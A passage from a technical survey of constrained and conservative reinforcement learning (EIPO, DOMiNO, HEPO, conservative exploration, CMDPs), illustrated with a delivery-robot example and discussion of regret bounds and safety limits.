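| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 137,036 |

In the first two games, EIPO did slightly better than the better of the two alternatives, and in Star Gunner it more than doubled the score. In the last two, it did worse than an agent without a bonus, which the constraint is supposed to prevent. EIPO fell short of that agent in about a dozen games, mostly by small margins, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

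The constraint seems to be responsible for much of the benefit. A comparison method that also trained two similar policies, but without the constraint, improved little on an agent without a bonus. Chen and colleagues also tried five weights for the RND bonus on six games. No single weight worked well across the games, and EIPO did better than RND even when RND used the best of the five weights for each game.

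EIPO was less consistent with another bonus, which rewards the agent when it predicts the consequences of its actions poorly. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colors when the player dies, so this bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in score. It still performed poorly with this bonus in the racing game Enduro. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EIPO's inability to switch the bonus off completely, since a larger λ only reduces the bonus's relative weight.

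### Many policies within a fraction of the optimum

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use a similar constraint to train a set of policies that perform the same task in different ways. DOMiNO maximizes the diversity of the set while requiring each policy to satisfy

J(π) ≥ α · J*

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning. With α = 0.9, each policy's return may be up to 10% below the best achievable return. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) had used the same constraint but added policies one at a time, whereas DOMiNO trains them all together.

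To measure diversity, DOMiNO averages features such as joint positions and velocities over the states that each policy visits. The diversity of the set depends on how far each policy's average is from that of its nearest neighbor. If φ(s) is the vector of features in state s, and ψi and ψj are the averages for policy i and its nearest neighbor j, policy i receives the diversity reward

φ(s) · (ψi − ψj)

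A policy that leans left more than its neighbor earns a reward for leaning further left. In another version, policies attract each other once they are more than a chosen distance apart, so the designer can set how different they should be.

The first policy trains only on the task, and its return serves as the estimate of J*. Each of the others trains on

w · task reward + (1 − w) · diversity reward

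The weight w is a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0.5 and is kept between 0 and 1. If the first policy earns 900 and α is 0.9, the others must earn at least 810. The weight rises for a policy that earns less than this and falls for one that earns more.

In one test with α = 0.9, DOMiNO found ten policies that made a simulated two-legged walker stand up. Some stood on both legs and others on one, with the free leg stretched forward or backward. When fixed weights replaced the multipliers, small changes in the weights switched the result between good performance with little variety and poor performance with much variety.

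A lower α, which loosens the constraint, usually led to more diversity, but not always when the walker had to walk. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that "half walking" may be less stable than walking well, so there are fewer ways to do it. They also note that the multiplier tends to push each policy's return down toward the minimum, because any surplus can be traded for diversity, so a designer can expect the policies to use most of the tolerance.

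DOMiNO has no convergence guarantee for this use. Its algorithm comes from a theory of convex problems, and maximizing diversity is not one.

### A percentage depends on the zero point

The ratio constraint is a return-level tolerance of ε = (1 − α)J*. If the best return is 100 and α is 0.9, a policy's return may fall 10 below the best return. Adding 100 to every policy's return would not change how the policies rank, but it would double the permitted loss to 20, while a fixed tolerance would stay at 10.

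The ratio fails when the best return is negative, as when the reward consists of unavoidable penalties. If J* is −10, α = 0.9 requires a return of at least −9, which no policy can achieve. If rewards are never negative, α = 0 removes the constraint. A percentage of the best return is therefore meaningful only if a return of zero is meaningful, for instance because it represents complete failure at the task.

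### Adapting to changed conditions

A varied set of policies may include one that still works after the environment changes. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by altering the simulated walker or its surroundings, for example by repeatedly disabling two of its joints. They ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes under the new conditions, selected the best, and evaluated it for another 40.

The selected policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task after small changes, and got 1.5 to 2 times the return after large ones. Ten policies trained without the diversity reward did no better than one, so the benefit came from diversity and not from having more policies to choose from.

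SMERL is an earlier method that adds a diversity reward only while a policy meets the return requirement. It did about as well as DOMiNO when its additional weight, which DOMiNO does not need, was well chosen.

The agent still has to try several policies after the change to find one that works, although about 30 episodes in total were enough to outperform the single policy. On a real robot with a broken joint, some of these trials could end in falls, which the constraint would not prevent because it applied to returns in the original environment.

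### Separate tolerances for a walking robot

Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, adapted DOMiNO for Solo12, a four-legged robot. They argue that a constraint on total return does not show which objective the agent sacrifices. If the task and smooth movement each contribute 100 to the best return, α = 0.9 allows a total loss of 20, all of which could come from smooth movement.

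They therefore divided the reward into three groups, each with its own ratio: 0.9 for reaching the target; 0.8 for discouraging large torques, tilting and contact by body parts other than the feet; and 0.7 for style, such as facing the target. The weight on diversity is one minus the largest of the three multipliers, so diversity has its full influence only when the policy satisfies all three constraints.

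After training in simulation, the policies got a physical robot past a box 1.4 meters wide and 18 centimeters high. With some policies, the robot jumped onto the box, and with others, it went around to the left or right. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the controller was given the box's position, so the test did not require the robot to recognize the obstacle.

The three ratios did not work independently. Strict requirements for the task and for smooth movement also kept the style return well above its minimum. The return for smooth movement was harder to control, perhaps because its reward multiplies several terms.

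### Variety that training never discovers

The constraint leaves room for different policies, but the agent still has to find them. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) reports that DOMiNO often fails to find them when a robot has to handle objects. When a simulated arm had to press a button, all the policies in a training run often pressed it with the same part of the arm.

Braun and colleagues explain this by how diversity and the constraint interact. Once a policy has learned one way to push an object, trying another usually lowers its return at first. The multiplier then puts more weight on the task, and the policy goes back to the way it learned first. Contact adds to the difficulty because the object doesn't move until the robot touches it, so most small variations in the robot's movement don't affect the object.

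To fix this, they search for whole movements first. They describe each movement as a smooth curve with a few control points and use an evolutionary algorithm to find curves that are varied and close to optimal. Moving one control point can take the arm around the other side of an obstacle, which random changes to single steps rarely do. They then train policies that can react to what happens, using equal parts new experience and data from the best quarter of the recorded movements.

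In four simulated tasks, this curriculum produced 1.5 times as much diversity as the strongest alternative, with similar task performance. All methods used the same total number of simulation steps. When policies were trained on the recorded movements without a diversity reward, they became similar again.

Braun and colleagues also changed how DOMiNO estimates J*. They use the highest return that any policy has reached so far, so the requirement never falls during training. But starting the estimate at the best return from the movement search made the results worse. A requirement that rises gradually leaves the policies free to vary early on.

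### A heuristic policy as the reference

EIPO's reference, a policy trained on the task reward alone, can be too weak in robotics. If the task reward is 1 for opening a cabinet and 0 otherwise, the policy may never open it. Designers therefore add a heuristic reward, such as one for moving the hand toward the door. As with curiosity, the agent may then pursue the heuristic reward and neglect the task.

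Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use a policy trained only on the heuristic reward as the reference. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), maximizes the sum of the task and heuristic returns, subject to

J_task(π) ≥ J_task(π_H)

where π_H is the heuristic policy. HEPO trains both policies at once. Each collects half of the data and learns from all of it, which avoids EIPO's alternating stages. The multiplier works as in EIPO.

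On 29 simulated robotic tasks with carefully designed heuristics, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but did not beat the heuristic-only policy.

Lee and colleagues then gave twelve graduate students a short time to design heuristic rewards for opening a cabinet. With the students' rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 and ordinary PPO scored 0.44, on a scale where 1 is PPO's score with the original, expert-designed reward. These figures average the middle half of the runs. HEPO did better than PPO with nine of the twelve rewards.

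Two of the students had accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A heuristic policy trained on such a reward is likely to do badly at the task, which makes the constraint easy to satisfy. Any success then has to come from the task reward in HEPO's objective. In general, HEPO's constraint compares the policy with a reference that may be far from optimal, and HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the task.

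### Good episodes can pay for bad ones

All of these constraints apply to an average. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for each completed trip, the best policy completes every trip, and α is 0.9. A policy that abandons every tenth trip to explore the building earns an average of 9 per trip, so it satisfies the constraint.

If the reward also includes a penalty of 50 for falling down the stairs, a fall lowers the robot's return by 60, including the lost delivery, and the constraint allows one fall in 60 trips. Limiting falls to one in 10,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10,000. But large penalties can stop the robot from doing anything useful. When Braun and colleagues greatly increased the collision penalty in the button task, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the button. With the curriculum, all the policies still pressed it, though they earned less reward than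 before.

During training, even the average may break the limit. A multiplier rises only after the estimated return has dropped, and then takes time to have an effect. In EIPO, no update changes λ by more than 0.05, so doubling the initial weight of 1.5 on the task reward takes at least 30 updates, during which the mixed policy may keep falling short. The reference is also low at first, so very poor policies can satisfy the constraint. Cheng and colleagues reduce the problem by training all policies on the task alone for 800 of the 2,000 rounds before the multipliers start to adapt. This brings the policies close to the expert's level before they begin to vary, but they still have to learn the task by trial and error.

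All the learning in these experiments took place in games or simulators, so constraint violations during training did no damage. A method could safely add a curiosity bonus on a physical robot only if it also restricted the policies it runs while learning.

### Harm that the task reward leaves out

Constraining the task return protects people only if the task reward accounts for harm to them. If the delivery robot's reward counts only deliveries, EIPO's constraint requires the robot to cut through groups of people, just as ranking delivery above safety did when the slack was small. The bonus might make this worse, because people move unpredictably and could stay novel, like the objects in the maze corridor.

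HEPO's constraint does not protect the heuristic reward, which may contain some of the terms that discourage rough behavior. In the cabinet task, the heuristic reward includes a penalty on the arm's actions, while the task reward depends only on whether the arm opened the cabinet. A policy that wrenches the door open and one that opens it gently therefore satisfy the constraint equally well. To discourage rough behavior reliably, a designer has to include it in the task reward or constrain it separately, as Cheng and colleagues did for torque and unwanted contact.

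The size of the penalty matters too. In Braun and colleagues' original button task, the penalty for a collision with force F is 0.2 · tanh(F/20), which levels off at 0.2. A force of 20 reduces the reward by 0.15 per step, and a force ten times as large reduces it by only 0.2. A policy could therefore make its collisions much more violent with little effect on its return.

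## Conservative exploration: never much worse than a known baseline

EIPO and HEPO have to train their reference policy alongside the learner. An organization that already runs a working system can use its current policy as a better reference. Conservative exploration requires the learner to perform nearly as well as this baseline policy while it looks for a better one. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea as a way to maintain revenue while trying new options. In a bandit problem, the learner faces the same choice repeatedly and its actions don't affect a state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to tasks where actions do affect the state.

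### What to require

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy, the baseline, completes an average of 10 deliveries per shift, and its owner accepts a loss of 10%. The owner might demand that at every moment the robot has made at least 90% of the deliveries the baseline would have. Garcelon and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee this. Even under the best possible policy, the robot may meet blocked corridors on its first shift and fall behind. A margin for bad luck would have to grow with the square root of time, which would make the requirement looser and looser.

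They also reject two alternatives. The first is a policy's long-run average reward, which may differ greatly from what the agent earns during the time it runs the policy. The second is an average over all the ways learning could have gone, but the agent experiences only one of them and cannot estimate the rest reliably.

Their solution is to count the expected returns of the policies that the learner actually chose. For tasks that consist of separate episodes, such as shifts, the constraint after every episode k is

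V(π1) + V(π2) + … + V(πk) ≥ (1 − α) · k · Vb

where V(π) is the expected return of policy π over one episode and Vb is the baseline's. Here α is the permitted fraction of loss, so α = 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 in DOMiNO's notation. The constraint has to hold with high probability, since the learner can only estimate the returns of new policies. An unlucky shift under a good policy does not violate it.

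Du, Wang and Huang, in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, constrain the reward that the learner actually receives. Their default option, unlike a robot's baseline, always gives the same reward, so the learner can accumulate enough reward to offset bad luck.

### Saving and spending a budget

Each baseline shift earns 10 while the requirement rises by 9, so the shift adds 1 to a budget. For an exploratory policy, the learner counts a lower estimate that the true return very probably exceeds. The table shows the robot's progress over twelve shifts.

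| Shifts | Policy | Counted return per shift | Counted total | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Baseline | 10 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 6 | Exploratory | 4 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 7–9 | Baseline | 10 | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| 10 | Exploratory | 6 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 11 | Exploratory | 9.5 | 99.5 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 12 | Exploratory | 11 | 110.5 | 108 | 2.5 |

The robot must save for five shifts before its first experiment. By the eleventh shift, it has learned enough to count on more than 9 deliveries from its new policy, so exploring adds to the budget. From then on, it needs the baseline only to try something much more uncertain.

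The episodic algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, CUCB-VI, repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from past episodes, with a margin of error for each.
2. It finds the policy that would earn the most if every unknown were as favorable as the margins allow. This optimism leads it to try actions it knows little about.
3. It calculates a lower estimate for the same policy by making the unknowns unfavorable.
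4. It runs the policy if the constraint would still hold when it counts this lower estimate. Otherwise, it runs the baseline for the episode.

CUCB-VI updates its model only after exploratory episodes, so the robot would learn nothing during the first five shifts. CUCRL2, the version for tasks without episodes, also learns from the baseline's data.

Tasks without episodes are harder because an exploratory policy may leave the agent in a state where even the baseline does badly, so running the baseline doesn't rebuild the budget right away. The proof for CUCRL2 assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel's crashed helicopter violates even the weaker assumption that some policy does. CUCB-VI instead assumes that each episode starts afresh, which is false for a robot that broke down on its previous shift.

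### What caution costs

Regret is again the total shortfall from the best policy's expected return, V*. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, improve on the original bound and show that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, regret over K episodes need not exceed

√(H³SAK) + H³SA · Δ / (αVb · (αVb + Δ))

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and Δ = V* − Vb the baseline's distance from the optimum. The first term is the regret of a good unconstrained learner. The second is the regret added by the constraint, and it barely grows with the number of episodes. Yang and colleagues also prove that no conservative learner can do substantially better on every problem.

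If the best policy completes 12 deliveries per shift, the fraction in the second term is 2/(1 × 3) ≈ 0.67. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% raises the fraction to about 9.5, which makes the second term about fourteen times as large.

The loss from exploring conservatively stays limited because the learner falls behind only temporarily. Suppose an unconstrained learner's regret after t shifts is 60√t. The best policy makes 3 more deliveries per shift than the required 9, so the learner is 60√t − 3t deliveries short of the requirement. This deficit peaks at 300 after 100 shifts and disappears after 400. The robot could run the baseline for 300 shifts, building a surplus of 1 delivery per shift, and then explore without any checks. Yang and colleagues call this method Budget-Exploration. It requires knowing Δ in advance, so they also give a version that checks lower estimates as it runs,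 much like CUCB-VI.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a maintenance task with 121 states, in which the agent decides when to replace worn components. The baseline earned 0.82 per step, the best policy earned 0.89, and the tolerance was 0.1%. An unconstrained learner violated the constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never violated it, though it learned more slowly. On a grid of twelve squares with a pit, the unconstrained learner violated a 5% tolerance 83% of the time in the first 300 episodes.

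As with DOMiNO, a percentage of the return is meaningful only if zero return is meaningful. The grid's rewards ranged from −20 for the pit to 10 for the goal, and Garcelon and colleagues rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, an ordinary step, which originally had a reward of −2, now has a reward of 0.6. An agent that wanders for ten ordinary steps without reaching the goal then earns 6 out of a possible 10, so losing 5% of the return means losing more than 5% of the improvement over wandering.

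### A limit for every episode

Budget-Exploration satisfies the constraint even though the robot may average only 6 deliveries a shift for 100 shifts in a row. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) object that each episode may involve a different patient or student. Good results for earlier patients do not help the patient on whom the algorithm uses its budget.

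They instead limit the loss within each episode. At every step, the learner compares the baseline's value in the current state with the Q-value of the chosen action, assuming the baseline takes over afterward. The sum of the shortfalls must stay below a limit η. An action that is better than the baseline's does not cancel an earlier loss. Planning with slack counts losses in the same way, but relative to the optimum instead of a baseline. In tests on sepsis and HIV treatment, the method learned about as efficiently as existing algorithms, with far fewer violations. But the proof assumes that no single action loses more than η/2. Cutting through a group of people loses 6 compared with waiting, so η would have to be at least 12, enough to allow two such actions in every episode.

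*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires every policy the learner runs to have an expected return of at least m. The tolerance κ = Vb − m is how far that return may fall below the baseline's expected return, Vb. Surplus return from earlier episodes can no longer offset a bad one, so the learner has to combine the baseline with new behaviour within each episode.

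Their algorithm, StepMix, first computes an optimistic policy. It then considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. Suppose a shift has four legs, the minimum is 9, and the robot has these lower estimates:

| Legs under the baseline | Lower estimate |
|---|---|
| All four | 9.8 |
| First three | 9.5 |
| First two | 8.5 |
| First only | 6 |
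| None | 3 |

The lower estimate is 9.5 if the robot follows the baseline for three legs and 8.5 if it does so for two, so only the three-leg policy reaches the minimum of 9. These two policies differ only on the third leg, so StepMix randomizes there, choosing the optimistic action with probability (9.5 − 9)/(9.5 − 8.5) = 0.5 to bring the lower estimate to exactly 9. As the estimates improve, the robot switches to the optimistic policy earlier in the shift and eventually follows it throughout. If no combination reaches the minimum, the robot runs the baseline to collect more data.

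A second algorithm, EpsMix, picks a policy at random once, at the start of the episode. With the same estimates, it would run the optimistic policy for a whole shift with probability 0.8/6.8, or about once in 8.5 shifts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may fall below the minimum and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. For people who meet the robot on such a shift, the guarantee offers little more than a cumulative constraint would.

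StepMix's guarantee also applies to expected return. Li and colleagues motivate the constraint with a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk, but a robot following a policy with a good average return can still fall.

The main terms of StepMix's regret bound are

√(H³SAK) + H³SA · Δ / κ²

The first term is again the regret without a constraint. In the cumulative case, where κ = αVb, the second term has κ(κ + Δ) in the denominator instead of κ². The two versions of this term differ by a factor of 1 + Δ/κ, which depends on the tolerance, although Li and colleagues describe them as equal up to a constant. For the robot, with Δ = 2, the second term is about 3 times as large for a guarantee on every shift as for a cumulative one when κ = 1, and 21 times as large when κ = 0.1. These are ratios of bounds, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

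Li and colleagues also show that the learner can start from recorded data instead of a known baseline. It needs a number of recorded episodes proportional to 1/κ², so halving the tolerance κ requires four times as many.

The experiments were very small, with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. StepMix and EpsMix never violated the constraint, whereas an unconstrained learner violated it early in training. In another test, Li and colleagues compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP, which handle general cost limits. DOPE stopped following the baseline policy sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped following it.

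### Testing a policy on past data

These algorithms rely on a table of estimated transition probabilities, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates a candidate policy's return directly from episodes that earlier policies generated.

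Their method reweights the old episodes. If the candidate is twice as likely as the earlier policies to produce a recorded shift, that shift counts double. The lower estimate is the weighted average of the returns minus a margin for uncertainty. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, runs the candidate only if the cumulative constraint would still hold with this estimate. Its bound on the extra regret from running the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

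Like LexiSafe, the method cannot evaluate behavior that the data do not cover, so the candidate has to act somewhat like the earlier policies. The weights also become unreliable over long episodes because the probabilities multiply. If a candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the earlier policy to choose each of an episode's 50 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of about 9,100. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias.

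The theoretical margins were too wide in practice. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, Daoudi and colleagues capped the margin at 20, while the baseline's return was 17. COPTIMIST still never violated the constraint, but the proof no longer applies because they chose the cap for performance.

For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues replace the weights with neural networks that learn the candidate's Q-values from past data. Several networks train on different parts of the data, and the lower estimate of the Q-value is their average minus a multiple of their disagreement. On two simulated running robots, the learner satisfied the constraint most of the time. However, they had to tighten the requirement because the networks overestimated returns, and they used a smaller multiple for one robot because it needed more exploration. Each result comes from only three runs. The approach is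 practical, but as with PSQD, the protection depends on a learned estimate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly returned to bandits, with new kinds of feedback and stricter limits. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers, as when people compare two answers from a language model. Comparisons reveal differences in quality but not its absolute level, so a lower bound on total quality can stay loose forever. Under the older safety test, the learner may then keep returning to the baseline even when it has plenty of data.

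Deb and colleagues score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on the difference between the two. The best item scores 0.5. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.1, the required average is (1 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.36, so each time the learner chooses the baseline, it adds 0.04 to the budget.

Pairwise comparisons also let the algorithm learn when it returns to the baseline. Comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result, so the algorithm pairs it with the promising item it can learn most from. The pair always satisfies the constraint, which counts only the better of the two items. This suits search results, where the user can ignore a bad suggestion, but a robot cannot explore this way because it carries out every action it chooses.

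A fixed percentage lets the total loss grow without limit. At α = 0.1, the delivery robot may be 100 deliveries behind the baseline after 100 shifts and 1,000 behind after 1,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected cumulative loss to an amount that grows logarithmically, so multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds a fixed amount to the limit. It also describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues that keeps the expected loss constant. Both results depend on a baseline that already tries every option occasionally. Following such a baseline provides information about the alternatives without adding any loss relative to it, but an owner would be unlikely to choose one for a robot that can injure people.

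*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) has the strictest requirement, that the expected reward in every round be at least a certain fraction of the baseline's.

### How much protection a baseline gives

Unlike PSQD or the lexicographic Q-learner, a conservative learner protects the return starting with its first episode. It can do this because the designer supplies a policy that already works and, in most of these methods, a good estimate of that policy's return. For a system that has been running for years, the estimate can usually be calculated from historical records, but for a new robot, someone has to build the baseline policy first.

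The protection is only as good as the baseline. If the robot's baseline policy completes 2 deliveries per shift, a 10% tolerance lets performance drop to 1.8, even if the robot has since learned to complete 12. Xu and colleagues therefore recompute their baseline after each episode from all the data so far. Once the learner has found a treatment that works well, it is not allowed to use one that is much worse. The other methods keep the original baseline, although a learner with low regret will rarely perform that poorly.

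Most of these methods also require nonnegative rewards. The worst possible shift therefore earns 0 and uses up 9 deliveries' worth of budget, which nine baseline shifts replace. It is reasonable to treat lost deliveries this way, but not an injury.

### When the protected return is not the one that improves

These methods all protect the same return they improve, so, as with EIPO, the constraint does not cover harm that the reward leaves out. Protecting people from such harm requires a separate safety return, which changes the problem in two ways.

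First, the baseline has to be safe as well as productive. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes a baseline that satisfies the safety limit with some margin, and a better delivery policy doesn't increase that margin.

Second, caution sacrifices more deliveries when safety is a separate return. When the two returns are the same, the best policy easily satisfies the constraint. It completes 12 deliveries and needs only 9, so the robot can run it as soon as its estimate is accurate to within 3. With a separate safety return, the best permitted policy often lies exactly at the limit. Suppose the safety return must be at least −1 per shift, the baseline achieves −0.5, and the best permitted policy achieves exactly −1. If the robot's estimate for that policy could be off by 0.1, the robot can't run it on every shift. It could choose the baseline at random on one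 shift in five, which raises the expected safety return to −0.9 but loses 0.4 deliveries per shift. If the baseline's margin were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the robot would need the baseline on two shifts in five and would lose twice as many deliveries.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses such mixtures in its proof. Its algorithm keeps every episode within the limit with high probability, but the main term of its regret bound is proportional to √K/ξ, where ξ is the baseline's safety margin. A small margin therefore adds regret for as long as the agent is uncertain, whereas in conservative exploration the added regret is almost fixed. Existing algorithms with this safety guarantee all have the factor 1/ξ in their regret bounds, and Kitamura and colleagues say it is an open question whether a better algorithm could remove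 it.

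## Constrained Markov decision processes: fixed limits on expected cost

A rule that the robot's expected safety return must be at least −1 per shift defines a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This is an MDP with one reward to maximize and one or more expected costs to keep within fixed limits. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. With a single safety return, the task is to

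maximize J2(π), subject to J1(π) ≥ b

where the designer chooses the limit b. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network whose controller maximizes throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target. Many papers set an upper limit on a cost instead of a lower limit on a safety return, which only changes the signs.

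### Adjusting the weight on safety

Most learning algorithms for CMDPs use a Lagrange multiplier λ, as LPPO and EIPO do, and maximize an expression called the Lagrangian:

J2(π) + λ · (J1(π) − b)

A primal-dual method alternates between two steps. The primal step improves the policy for the current λ, and the dual step updates λ, keeping it at zero or above:

λ ← λ − β · (J1(π) − b)

Suppose the delivery robot must keep its expected Q1 at −0.5 or higher when it meets a group of people, and the step size β is 0.1. For simplicity, assume the primal step immediately finds the best action for the current λ.

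| Update | λ | Best action | Q1 − b | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cut through | −5.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | Cut through | −5.5 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | Go around | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 24 | 0.89 | Cut through | −5.5 | 1.44 |
| 25 | 1.44 | Go around | 0.1 | 1.43 |

Going around satisfies the limit with 0.1 to spare, so λ slowly falls. Once λ drops below about 0.893, cutting through becomes the best action again, which violates the limit and raises λ. From update 24 on, the robot cuts through at one in every 56 updates. Averaged over a full cycle, its Q1 is exactly −0.5, and no policy that satisfies the limit makes more deliveries. But after any single update, the policy either always goes around or always cuts through.

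Guarantees for primal-dual methods therefore usually apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, and the agent picks one at random each time it runs. Lu and colleagues call such mixtures impractical. The designer has to store every policy, and any one of them may violate the constraint badly. If the delivery robot drew a policy at the start of each shift, it would spend one shift in 56 cutting through every group it met.

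### A near-optimality tolerance as a constraint

Setting b = J1* − ε turns the constraint into J1(π) ≥ J1* − ε, which defines the near-optimal policy set. A return-level tolerance is therefore a CMDP constraint with a particular limit, so CMDP algorithms can enforce it. This limit differs from an ordinary one in how it is set and in how much freedom it leaves in choosing a policy.

In an ordinary CMDP, the designer sets the limit b to a fixed number. A near-optimality constraint depends on J1*, which the agent first has to estimate, as DOMiNO does by training a separate policy. If the estimate is too low, the limit is too lenient.

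An ordinary CMDP also does not rank its constraints. If no policy can satisfy the limits on both crashes and speeding, the problem has no solution, and its definition does not specify which limit to relax. A lexicographic order that ranks crashes first resolves this by setting the tolerance for speeding relative to the least speeding achievable while crashes stay within their own tolerance.

The size of ε matters because most theorems about CMDPs assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with a margin ζ > 0. With the limit at J1* − ε, no policy has a margin larger than ε, so the condition fails when ε = 0.

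The margin controls how large the multiplier can become. Let J2° be the best J2 within the limit and λ* the multiplier at the solution. Under the usual conditions, J2° is also the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ*. A policy with margin ζ and lower-priority return J2(safe) therefore cannot exceed it:

J2(safe) + λ*ζ ≤ J2°, so λ* ≤ (J2° − J2(safe)) / ζ

In the corridor, waiting has a margin of 0.5 and a delivery value of 1, and the best policy within the limit has a delivery value of about 4.09, so the multiplier can be at most 6.2. Its actual value is 0.893. Lu and colleagues use a general bound of about 2/((1 − γ)ζ) for rewards between 0 and 1, where ζ is the margin. At γ = 0.95, this bound is 80 for a margin of 0.5 and 4,000 for a margin of 0.01.

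The bound is infinite at ε = 0, but a suitable multiplier still exists in this example because any λ above 7.5 makes the robot wait. However, J1(π) − J1* is never positive, so the dual step can raise λ but never lower it. EIPO, the curiosity method that requires the optimal task return, avoids this problem because it compares the agent with an imperfect reference policy, which the agent can temporarily outperform.

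### Solving slack as a series of constrained problems

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein used this connection in 2015 to find exact solutions to planning problems with slack. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) describes and extends the procedure. The planner first minimizes the top-ranked cost with no constraints. It then minimizes the second cost while limiting the first to its optimum plus the slack, and continues down the ranking, adding one limit at a time. Each problem has a solution because the policy from the previous step satisfies all the limits.

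Pineda and colleagues solved each problem by linear programming. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For every state except the start and the goal, an equation sets the expected number of exits equal to the expected number of entries. Every expected cost is a weighted sum of these variables, so a limit on a cost adds only one linear inequality. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

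Miura and colleagues show with a small example why the solution may need these probabilities. An agent can take either of two paths to its goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path 30% of the time, for an expected second cost of 0.7. An agent that must always take the same path has to take the upper one, for a second cost of 1. Lexicographic value iteration also misses the better solution, and Pineda and colleagues showed that its policies can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

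Some designers may still prefer a policy without randomness because it is easier to interpret. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Linear programming has to consider every state, including those that no sensible plan would reach. Miura and colleagues start with a small part of the problem and use optimistic estimates of the cost beyond it. They repeatedly solve this partial problem and add the states at its edge that the current plan would reach. The search also reuses information from the first objective for the later ones. In their experiments, it found optimal policies without considering a large portion of the states.

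### Policies that depend on where the agent starts

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic, stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) that is optimal from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that this remains true for a finite lexicographic problem with discount factors below 1. In a CMDP, however, the best policy may have to randomize, and the best stationary policy may depend on the starting state.

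Suppose the delivery robot starts each shift in either a lobby or a hospital ward. Each has a shortcut that lowers the safety return by 1 but improves deliveries, by 3 in the lobby and by 2 in the ward. The expected safety return must be at least −0.5. If the robot starts equally often in both places, it should always take the shortcut in the lobby and never in the ward. If it always starts in the ward, it should take the shortcut there half of the time. The right behavior in the ward therefore depends on how much of the limit the robot uses in the lobby.

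Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms of expected utility theory. The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options not depend on what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. A CMDP violates this axiom, as the ward example illustrates. A lexicographic order satisfies independence but violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst of three options to be as good as the middle one. No such mixture exists if any chance of an injury is worse than every loss of deliveries.

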